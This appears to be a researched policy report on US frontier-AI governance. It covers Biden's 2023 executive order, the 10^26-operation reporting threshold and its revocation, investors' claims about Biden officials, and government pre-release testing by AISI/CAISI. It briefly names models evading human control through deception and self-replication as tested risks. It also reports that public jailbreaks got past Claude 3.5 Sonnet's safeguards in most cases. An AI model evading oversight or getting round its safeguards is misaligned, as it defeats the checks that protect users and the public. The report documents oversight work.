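Private money also reached OSTP, which wrote the Blueprint. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) drew on an earlier Politico report that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid OSTP staff. One of them, Marc Aidinoff, later became the office's chief of staff. In London, Harris announced that ten foundations had committed $200 million to causes that included workers' rights and preventing discrimination. If a donor's priorities are enough to discredit a policy, the work on present harms is open to the same charge.

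### What each side got from the order

The catastrophic-risk side won the only major new duty on private companies, the requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, security and test results. On most other measures the order was more evenly divided. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen listed its tasks by subject, lead agency and deadline in Public Citizen's *EO on AI*. Counting the entries in the safety section and the four sections on present harms gives these totals:

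| Part of the order | Tasks listed | With a deadline | What it asks of private parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 28 | 25 | Developers and owners of very large computing clusters must report to the government |
| Workers | 5 | 3 | Best practices for employers, and guidance on existing pay law |
| Civil rights | 12 | 9 | Guidance on hiring, housing and credit under existing law |
| Consumers, patients, passengers and students | 10 | 8 | Plans and guidance, with possible later regulation |
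| Privacy | 5 | 4 | No new duty |

The present-harm sections contain 32 tasks, slightly more than the 28 on safety. Four of the safety tasks also address a present harm, because they concern labelling and detecting AI-generated content, including sexual images made without consent. Counting these four as present-harm tasks changes the totals to 36 and 24.

Biden's order set fixed deadlines more often for safety tasks than for tasks on present harms, and the safety deadlines were shorter. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), divided the order into 150 requirements and found that 90 percent of those in the safety section had fixed deadlines, compared with 64 percent for civil rights and 50 percent each for workers and privacy. Counting from the day of signing, agencies had at most 270 days for a safety task but a full year for seven tasks in the sections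 on present harms. These differences matter because HAI's earlier research found that agencies had verifiably completed tasks with deadlines in previous AI orders at a considerably higher rate than tasks without them.

Responsibility for safety was also more concentrated. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, led more than a third of the safety tasks on Public Citizen's list. Work on present harms was spread among the departments of Justice, Labor, Health and Human Services, Housing, Agriculture, Transportation and Education, most of which had little AI expertise. This put people who knew housing or medicine in charge of rules for their own fields, but left no single agency responsible for the result.

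The clearest difference in the order's wording is between "shall" and "encouraged". Biden told the commerce secretary to require reports from developers. He only encouraged the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and other independent regulators to consider using their powers against fraud, bias and unfair competition. Much of this difference follows from the limits of presidential power rather than a ranking of priorities. Congress set up these regulators to act with some independence from the president, and the order excludes them from its definition of an agency. In a single sentence about tenant screening, Biden instructed the housing secretary to issue guidance and encouraged the consumer bureau to do the same. He also used "encouraged" in the safety section, when he asked independent regulators to help assess risks to critical infrastructure.

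The Blueprint had its greatest influence on section 10, which covered the government's own use of AI. Biden told OMB to set required minimum practices for systems that affect people's rights or safety, and several came from the Blueprint. Where appropriate, agencies would have to assess and reduce discriminatory effects, tell people when they were using AI, monitor systems after deployment and let people have a human reconsider an adverse decision. These duties went further than those on frontier developers in one respect, because an agency had to act on what it found. A developer whose model did badly in a biological weapons test had to report the result and describe any remedy, but the reporting rule did not require it to withhold the model. Section 10 applied only to the government, so it placed no new obligation on a private landlord or employer using the same software.

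The reporting duty also did not guarantee results the public could check. Stanford HAI still rated it "in progress" in its line-by-line tracker, whose progress ratings were last updated in June 2024, although the White House had declared the duty implemented in January. The Commerce Department had not disclosed which companies had to comply.

### How much the two agendas shared

Some of the conflict was only apparent, because officials planned under the order to use the same institutions for both kinds of harm. The order's definition of red-teaming covers discriminatory outputs, unexpected behaviour and misuse. NIST's framework for managing AI risk was to inform both the security guidelines for critical infrastructure and the minimum practices for government AI. The White House AI Council, which Reed would chair as deputy chief of staff for policy, brought the defence secretary and the director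 of national intelligence together with the labour and housing secretaries. The largest group of tasks in Stanford HAI's count, 21 of 150, was about hiring and keeping AI specialists in government, who were needed for both agendas.

This view is right about institutions but less convincing about the tests. An auditor looks for bias in a hiring tool by comparing its results for different groups of applicants. Specialists measure biological risk by comparing how far people get in planning an attack with and without the model. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. The systems at issue also differ. Biden tied the reporting duty to the computation used in training, which captures only very large models, while a small and simple program can wrongly deny someone housing or medical care. NIST could publish guidance on both subjects, but it would need different experts for each,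 and staff time spent on one was unavailable for the other.

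## The 2023 order's compute threshold and reporting duty

Executive Order 14110 defined dangerous general-purpose models by their abilities. Nobody can test a model's abilities before the model exists, so the duty to report depended on how much computation a company would use in training, which the company knows in advance. The duty took effect in January 2024 and lasted about a year, until Trump revoked the order.

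### From a definition to a number

Section 3(k) of the order created the legal category of "dual-use foundation model". Among other criteria, such a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data (such as the next word) without people labelling it first. It must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and work across a wide range of contexts.

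The rest of the definition requires that the model perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Biden gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

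The category also includes a model that someone could "easily" modify to do these things, even if the original cannot, and a model whose developer has added safeguards against dangerous use. Both provisions are sensible, because users find ways around safeguards and people who steal a model can remove them.

But a company cannot apply this definition before training, and in 2023 it had few agreed tests to apply afterwards. Biden therefore told the commerce secretary to write technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until then, section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, supplied interim triggers:

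- for general models, more than 10^26 operations in training (a 1 followed by 26 zeros);
- for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth as many;
- for computing clusters, a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations a second, in a single data centre whose machines are linked at over 100 gigabits a second.

The biological trigger does not fit the definition well. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences is not trained on broad data and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. But the trigger applies to "any model" above the figure, which suggests that officials wanted to cover the specialised tools that the companies' July 2023 promises had apparently left out.

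### What 10^26 operations means in practice

The model trigger counts all the operations used in training, so a company can reach it with many chips in a short time or fewer chips over a longer one. A chip that can perform about 10^15 operations a second might achieve 40 percent of that speed in practice, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or roughly 69 million chip-hours. A company with 20,000 of these chips would cross the threshold after about 145 days.

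Older chips take much longer to reach the order's threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At 40 percent of that speed, 20,000 A100s would need about 15 months.

Published estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The 20,000 faster chips could do that in 29 days. Estimates for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, are about 5 × 10^26 operations. That would take the same chips two years, or 200,000 of them 72 days. Outsiders produced these estimates because most well-known commercial developers do not disclose how much computation they use, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out.

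The cluster trigger was harder to reach than the model trigger. The 20,000 chips in the example have a combined top speed of 2 × 10^19 operations a second, a fifth of the cluster threshold, so their owner would have had to report the model but not the cluster. A reportable cluster needed about 100,000 such chips, enough to train a 10^26-operation model in a month.

In early 2024, no publicly known model met Biden's general threshold, though one appeared to meet the biological threshold, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The European Union set its AI Act threshold at 10^25 operations, so GPT-4 probably exceeds it but falls well below the American one. The high American threshold spared existing products and smaller firms and focused the reporting duty on the next generation of models. But officials would learn little about models already on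 the market unless they asked for more than the duty required.

### What companies had to report

The reporting duty applied to companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown an intent to develop one, so it began before training. These companies had to tell the government about current and planned training, including how they protected the process from sophisticated attackers. They also had to say who owned and held the model weights and how they protected them. They had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done in response.

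Until NIST issued guidance for those tests, companies had to share any results they had on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The interim list omitted chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the definition covers them. The interim duty applied only to testing that a company "has conducted", so it did not require companies to run any tests.

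Owners of clusters above the threshold had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Biden also wanted American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a very large model on their machines. He relied on emergency economic powers for this duty, and Commerce proposed a rule on it in January 2024.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to impose the order's main duty. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated that power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regularly surveys defence-related industries.

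On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. In *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn US Government*, a news story carried by Stanford Emerging Technology Review, commerce secretary Gina Raimondo said that companies would have to share information every time they trained a new large language model. She overstated the duty, which under the order applied only above the thresholds. Three days after the survey went out, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that it had used the act to "compel" reports.

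The reporting duty itself set no level of safety that systems had to meet, although Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said that the government wanted to know systems were safe before release and that companies had to "meet that bar" (Carrier Management, 2024). Companies had agreed on categories of test but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so two firms could report on biological risk after asking their models quite different questions.

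The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that companies had notified the department of test results, training plans and large clusters. It did not say how many companies had done so or what they had found. Hardly any model had crossed 10^26 operations by then, so the test results may have concerned models below the threshold, which a survey of companies could still cover.

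### The 2024 proposal and the revocation

Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. On 11 September 2024, BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made reporting routine. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it had trained a model above the threshold or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm that for seven more quarters before it could stop.

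BIS also revised the technical conditions:

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | No change |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Same figure, but in a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20, using the chips' lower speed rating |
| Cluster connections | Over 100 gigabits a second, in one data centre | Over 300 gigabits a second, with no mention of a single data centre |

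The lower rating matters because chip makers also quote higher speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which a chip skips some of the numbers. BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Without these rules, companies with identical equipment could disagree about whether they had to report.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. If all 15 had to report, that would be about 330 hours each, a trivial amount beside 69 million chip-hours. The information would remain confidential unless the president found that withholding it was contrary to the national defence. This protected trade secrets and security details, but it also kept the test results from the public.

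Public comments closed on 11 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He revoked Biden's order that day as one of 78 actions listed in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Its opening statement criticised diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation but did not mention AI, so the document gives no specific reason for ending the reporting duty.

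Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American AI dominance (Federal Register, 2025). Where they could not do so immediately, they were to grant companies every available exemption.

The reporting duty ended before the models it was designed for became public. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still reported that no known model had crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. By April, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that two publicly available models were above it.

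### Whether computation was the right trigger

Critics had objected to the threshold well before Trump revoked it. Omaar (2024) opposed computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the 10^26 figure arbitrary and argues that smaller models trained on less data can also set the frontier of capability. Computation measures the effort that goes into a model, and two models trained with the same amount can contain very different information about pathogens or software flaws.

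Heim and Koessler, who wrote the fullest defence of such thresholds, concede that computation is only a crude proxy for risk. They rely on a chain of correlations, each weaker than the one before. More training computation lowers a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability means more harm if someone misuses the model or it pursues the wrong aims. Still, a developer can easily calculate the amount of computation and estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. More computation also costs more, so a threshold mostly spares small firms. Direct measures of capability are better evidence of danger, but developers can't use them until the model exists.

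They conclude that regulators should use computation as a first filter and let tests of the model decide which precautions it needs. Biden's order fits this advice, since crossing 10^26 operations triggered reporting but no particular restriction. Reporting a harmless model above the threshold means some paperwork for its developer. The threshold is harder to defend for models below it, because a dangerous one may escape federal attention altogether.

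Improvements in efficiency make such misses more likely over time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that better data, optimisation and model designs can raise capability without more computation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise capability as much as using 5 to 20 times the training computation would. At the low end, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, the estimate for GPT-4, could perform like one trained at the American threshold.

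Biden had told the commerce secretary to keep the threshold up to date. Improving methods are a reason to lower it, but Heim and Koessler point out that there are also reasons to raise it. Frontier developers have been increasing their computation about fourfold each year, and as computing becomes cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more firms, including some whose models turn out to pose little risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. It also examines a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. Setting the threshold at a tenth of that run would cover a steady 14 to 16 models in the paper's median forecast. This would keep the workload manageable, but it would also remove a model from scrutiny when a rival trained a larger one, even though the first model had become no safer.

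A newer problem is that the training total leaves out inference-time computation, the work a model does while answering. On 12 September 2024, the day after BIS published its proposal, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it replies. Users can get better answers from such a model by letting it work for longer. The cluster reports would have helped a little because, as Heim and Koessler note, companies can use the same machines to train and run models. Red-team tests could also have revealed the added ability if testers had given the model enough time. Neither would have helped with a model small enough to stay below the threshold and run on an ordinary cluster.

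Reasoning models also make it harder to decide what counts as training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main run's compute, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent, and never more than about 14 percent, in the large models they knew of. Developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning after the main run, so that advice is now outdated. BIS had already defined training to include fine-tuning.

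The government also had to trust the companies to report their figures honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says Biden's order showed that the government can administer reporting based on computation, but finds that no regulator had an independent technical way to check the totals or detect undisclosed runs. Heim and Koessler say that external checks through cloud providers are possible in principle, but such checks are less useful when a developer owns its data centres.

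Critics objected on legal grounds that Biden had stretched a law about defence production to cover the safety of commercial software. BIS responded in the proposed rule that makers of aircraft, signals equipment and security software were adopting AI, so the government needed to know which models existed, whether they were reliable and how well companies protected them. BIS added that the government had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

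That argument is strong for training plans and security, which resemble what BIS asks about in its other surveys. It is weaker for self-replication tests on a chatbot that no defence contractor uses, and a permanent quarterly duty is a larger demand than an occasional study. Still, section 705 is broadly worded, the act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, and Biden was asking for information rather than blocking a product. The reporting duty would probably have been easier to defend in court than a power to stop a release, but Trump revoked the order, apparently before any court had decided the question.

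Congress could have removed the doubt. In April 2024, a group of senators wrote in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2024) that Congress should consider a permanent framework for extreme AI risks. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) surveyed the older statutes that agencies might use instead.

### Mandatory reporting since the revocation

As of autumn 2026, no public federal rule appears to require a developer to tell the government that it is training a frontier model or to share its safety test results. Trump's June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, did not restore the duty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order uses a classified assessment of cyber capabilities, rather than training computation, to identify the models it covers. The order's text in the Federal Register describes a voluntary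 framework for developers to give the government access before release.

The government may still receive much of the same information from companies that choose to cooperate, but it lost the legal demand that also covered companies unwilling to share it. Trump's revocation did not repeal section 705, so as long as Congress keeps that power in force, an administration could send developers another mandatory survey without a new law.

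## Tech investors' claims about Biden officials' private plans

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), say that Biden officials privately described a much harsher AI policy than the one the administration published. They claim that the government meant to limit AI to a few large companies under its control, that officials told them not to bother with AI start-ups, and that officials were ready to classify areas of mathematics, as the government had once done with nuclear physics. The two men did meet senior officials in 2024. No notes or recordings of the meetings appear to be public, and the officials who have spoken about their own conversations with Andreessen recall milder remarks.

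### How the account changed

In *Trump Vs. Biden*, a podcast episode of 16 July, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) endorsed Trump and promoted their essay "The Little Tech Agenda" ("Little Tech" is their name for start-ups). Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* reprints a passage in which Horowitz complained that White House officials thought they knew that start-ups would not matter and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, reports that Andreessen said Biden's 2023 order would create "an OPEC of AI". Andreessen asked whether officials misunderstood what they were doing or were deliberately setting up a cartel.

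Andreessen told a stronger version after Trump won. On Joe Rogan's podcast in late November, he said officials had described plans for "full government control" of a small number of large companies. He said they told him "don't even start startups" because the government would not permit them to succeed (transcript in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*). The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* quotes him putting the number at "two or three companies". In December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that AI start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist", as quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media group.

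In January 2025, Andreessen gave Ross Douthat of the New York Times a fuller account, which Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reproduces at length. He said the conversation took place during a trip to Washington in May 2024, and he described the limit of two or three companies as the administration's agenda for a second term. He said officials also told him that the days when people could write code and release it on the internet were over.

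On the July podcast, about two months after the trip, Horowitz described a forecast about the market, but by November Andreessen was describing a government decision. If officials had announced in May that they would allow two or three companies, Andreessen already had the answer when he asked in July whether they wanted a cartel. His question may have been rhetorical, and he may have held something back. Still, the July version was closer to the events, and it is less damning on this point.

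A sympathetic conservative blogger at Power Line (2024) could not tell from the version told on Joe Rogan's podcast whether someone from the administration had laid out such a plan at a meeting, or who had done so. He thought it sounded as if someone had, but he found that improbable.

### The meetings and the replies

Horowitz said on the July podcast that he and Andreessen had met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. He said they had also tried to meet Biden but failed. Neither investor appears to have said publicly which official made the remarks. Andreessen's descriptions of the officials also vary. In the Weiss interview, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), he spoke of young staff who were "radicalized" and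 "out for blood". He told Douthat that he had met "very senior people" in the White House's "inner core", though both groups could have been present.

The Biden administration had published more than 1.6 million White House visitor log entries by October 2024 (White House, 2024). An entry can help confirm who visited and when, but it does not record what anyone said.

Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, gave the most detailed reply in March 2025, when the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein played him a recording of Andreessen's account. According to Metacast's transcript, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and that Andreessen had raised concerns about start-ups and competitiveness. When Klein asked whether the account matched that conversation, Buchanan did not answer yes or no but pointed to the administration's record on competition.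 He added that the economics of ever-larger models push the industry toward big companies, and that the administration had worked against this. His reply fell short of a flat denial, and he could not speak for meetings he had not attended.

In an interview just before he left office, published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Sullivan recalled Andreessen urging him to consider the benefits of the world running AI applications on American technology, as well as the dangers. Sullivan thought the point was fair. He may have been remembering a different meeting from the one that alarmed Andreessen.

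Sam Altman of OpenAI also disputed the account, saying he had heard of no such plan in his own meetings with the administration, TechCrunch reported. But OpenAI would clearly have benefited from a market limited to two or three firms, so he had a reason to deny the plan, and officials might not have told him about it. The investors' interests are mixed. Their firm makes its money by funding start-ups, but it also owns part of OpenAI, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence.

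Horowitz supports Andreessen's account, and his support carries some weight because he was there, but he is a business partner with the same stake in the argument. Without notes or an independent witness, nobody outside the meetings can establish who said what, or whether an official was stating a plan, making a prediction or answering a hypothetical question. One reading that fits most of the evidence is that an official said frontier models would soon cost so much that only a few companies could build them, and that the government would have to oversee those companies closely. An investor in start-ups could easily hear this as a plan to shut him out.

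### What the administration published

Biden's published policy did not limit the number of AI companies. Buchanan pointed out that the 2023 order had a long section on competition and that the White House budget office told agencies to buy AI from a wide range of vendors. The order's reporting requirement did not block releases, and it applied only to models so large that few start-ups could afford to train one.

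The claim about releasing code can be checked against a report that the Commerce Department published on 30 July 2024, two weeks after the investors' podcast. The report covered open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. These models matter to start-ups, which can build products on them without paying to train their own.

The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which wrote the report, asked what danger open weights add beyond that from closed models and information people can already find. It judged the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence, test models against agreed warning signs and act if the risks grew. Buchanan summarised the conclusion the same way.

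That is hard to reconcile with officials having decided two months earlier that the days of publishing models were over. It is compatible with restrictions in a second term, which is when Andreessen said the plan would take effect. But it contradicts the later claim in a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026) that Biden's policy "locked American innovation behind walls" and left open models to China. Meta released open-weight models throughout the period, and the administration did not stop it.

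In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required licences to send advanced AI chips to most of the world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. It also placed the first export controls on model weights, covering closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Models whose weights the developer had published were exempt, so a company could escape the control by publishing. It would be strange for officials who wanted to end the publication of model weights to include this exemption. The rule also left American companies free to train and sell models at home.

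The investors could still find some support in the rule, which treated the weights of the most powerful models as sensitive security technology and offered a general authorisation for data centres abroad that suited large cloud companies much better than small ones. Rules can favour big firms without anyone intending it, because a big firm can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over far more sales. That is a reasonable objection to much of what the administration did, but Andreessen alleged a deliberate ban. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it.

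### Nuclear secrecy as a precedent

The investors have been most consistent about the third claim, though their wording has shifted. In July 2024, Andreessen gave what he called a "verbatim" quote from an official, who said that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and "will classify any area of math" that seemed to lead in a bad direction. Speaking to Douthat six months later, he described a conditional threat, that the government would do this if it needed to. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, from February 2026, Horowitz said he had argued that regulating models amounted to outlawing mathematics, and that one official replied, "Yes, we can do that", citing nuclear physics in the 1940s. In this version, the official claimed that the government could do it, without saying that it would. All three versions include the comparison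 with nuclear physics, so an official quite likely made it.

The comparison has a historical basis. American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940, and the wartime bomb project then worked in secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about designing atomic weapons and producing their fuel secret unless the government released it, so even a private scientist's idea could be secret from the moment he had it. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal court to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after another publication printed similar material.

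But the secrecy covered weapons, fuel production and, at first, nuclear power. Universities kept teaching nuclear physics and publishing research on it, so the official Andreessen cites was wrong about the field as a whole if he or she said that the research "vanished", as Andreessen claims. Horowitz has wondered whether secrecy explains why fundamental physics has progressed so slowly since Einstein and John von Neumann, but he offers no evidence and admits that he does not know what the government classified. He also notes that Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design anyway.

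Congress has passed no equivalent of the 1946 act for AI. Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and they cannot classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security. A president could therefore make the government's own AI research secret and impose secrecy on contractors. To make a start-up's algorithm secret, the government would generally need other powers, such as the law that lets agencies keep some patent applications secret, or a new statute, which would face a serious free-speech challenge. Linear algebra, which Andreessen worried would become a state secret, is already in textbooks all over the world.

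Besides keeping nuclear knowledge secret, governments can guard uranium and plutonium, which someone who knows how to build a bomb still needs. AI's nearest equivalent is the advanced chip, and the Biden administration focused on controlling chips.

### From the endorsement to the president's science council

Andreessen told Rogan that the thing to do after such a meeting is endorse Trump. AI was one of several reasons, though. In July he had called a proposed tax on unrealised investment gains the "final straw", and both men also complained at length about the treatment of cryptocurrency firms. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* reported that he gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, and disclosed that he had been a small early investor in The Free Press itself. After the election, he said he was spending about half his time at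 Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, where he advised on policy and appointments.

Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order, months before the investors' trip to Washington, so they did not give him the idea. Their influence is easier to see after he took office. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported that the firm had become the first outsider top White House officials called when considering moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans.

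David Sacks, another venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and directed the suspicion of a cartel at a particular company. In October 2025, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on the dangers of AI, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reported that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy", which he said was hurting start-ups. Clark called the criticism "perplexing", according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,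 were sincere.

A company can sincerely believe its own warnings and still profit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The suspicion that AI companies wanted such rules has some basis. In May 2023, Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government license the most capable models, though he wanted smaller companies spared. But Biden's order created no licensing requirement. Buchanan said the companies had not known that the order's reporting requirement was coming and were not all pleased, and he called the idea that they had asked for it "simply not true". He has an interest in saying so, but the requirement did fall mainly on the largest developers.

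On 1 March 2026, Sacks called Andreessen's account true and added that the Biden officials responsible had gone to work for Anthropic, MRC Free Speech America reported. Some Biden officials did join the company, including Tarun Chhabra, formerly of the National Security Council, who leads its national security policy work, according to the radio station WFMD. The station also lists Republican hires, including a deputy chief of staff from Trump's first White House. An official's later job is poor evidence of what they said in May 2024, and Sacks did not serve under Biden, so his endorsement does not add a firsthand account.

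The capture argument also applies to the investors. According to the Revolving Door Project, an anonymous former White House official told Bloomberg that a16z's chief lobbyist could veto any proposal on AI. That is one person's description, relayed by a critic, but the firm's access is well documented. Sacks and Andreessen also gained seats on PCAST, the president's council of science advisers, with Sacks as a co-chair. The council can only advise, but Sacks also had more direct influence and helped delay the order on frontier models that Trump signed in June 2026.

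## Government testing of frontier models, August 2024 to May 2026

In 2024 the federal government began testing frontier models before release, with the developers' consent, and the testing continued after Trump returned to office. A small office within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, does this work. The Biden administration set it up after the 2023 order as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office has never had the power to demand a model or stop a release.

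### The first agreements and tests

Biden's reporting duty gave the government whatever test results a company already had. On 29 August 2024, AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to the models themselves. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after public release, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) pointed out that the agreements are not legally binding, so the institute depended on the companies' continued goodwill. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed the announcement amid a growing push to regulate catastrophic risk, notably in California, where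 legislators had just passed a safety bill. The governor vetoed the bill a month later.

That autumn, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They asked the models questions with known answers, gave them software tools and multi-step tasks in a virtual environment, and had scientists examine how the models worked. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new models with slightly older ones. The table combines results from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

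| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level cyber tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

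The third row shows the model's improvement as a share of the best human improvement, and the other rows show the share of tasks solved. Neither model was far ahead of its predecessors. o1's clearest gain was in the American cyber test, where it solved three cryptography problems that none of the comparison models solved.

The scores were also unstable from one round of testing to the next. The four comparison models in December were the same four that the institutes had tested in November, including the upgraded Sonnet. The best score among those four fell from 57 to 49 percent on improving machine-learning models and rose from 36 to 46 percent on the British cyber tasks. Neither summary explains these shifts, which are as large as most of the gaps between models. NIST warned that the findings were preliminary and that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

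The biology results matter more for catastrophic risk. Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on most sets of multiple-choice research questions. When AISI gave it bioinformatics tools, its scores rose and sometimes exceeded the experts'. o1 also did better with the tools, especially on questions about DNA and protein sequences. An attacker would use such tools, so testing the model alone understates the danger. Still, answering research questions is several steps removed from making a weapon. The British institute did not publish its own biology results.

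AISI also tested Sonnet with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In most cases, the model gave answers it should have refused. British testers also routinely got past the safeguards. NIST noted that developers may have other protections against misuse, so this result could not establish how risky the model was.

The institutes shared their findings with both companies before release. They did not declare either model safe or unsafe, and the summaries mention no score that would have led to a delay. The results became public four weeks after Sonnet's release and two weeks after o1's.

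### Who was to test for what

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024). It made AISI the main point of contact for AI developers and the lead for unclassified testing before release. Other agencies were to run classified tests in their own fields. A realistic question about a nuclear weapon may itself contain secrets, so an office without access to those secrets cannot write it, and the government cannot safely send it to a company.

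| Risk | Lead | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour | AISI | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | 180 days |
| Cyber, classified | National Security Agency (NSA) | Build the ability to test models rapidly for help with offensive operations | 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Seek to build a rapid testing capability | 120 days |
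| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Complete first evaluations, within 30 days of receiving a model | 180 days |
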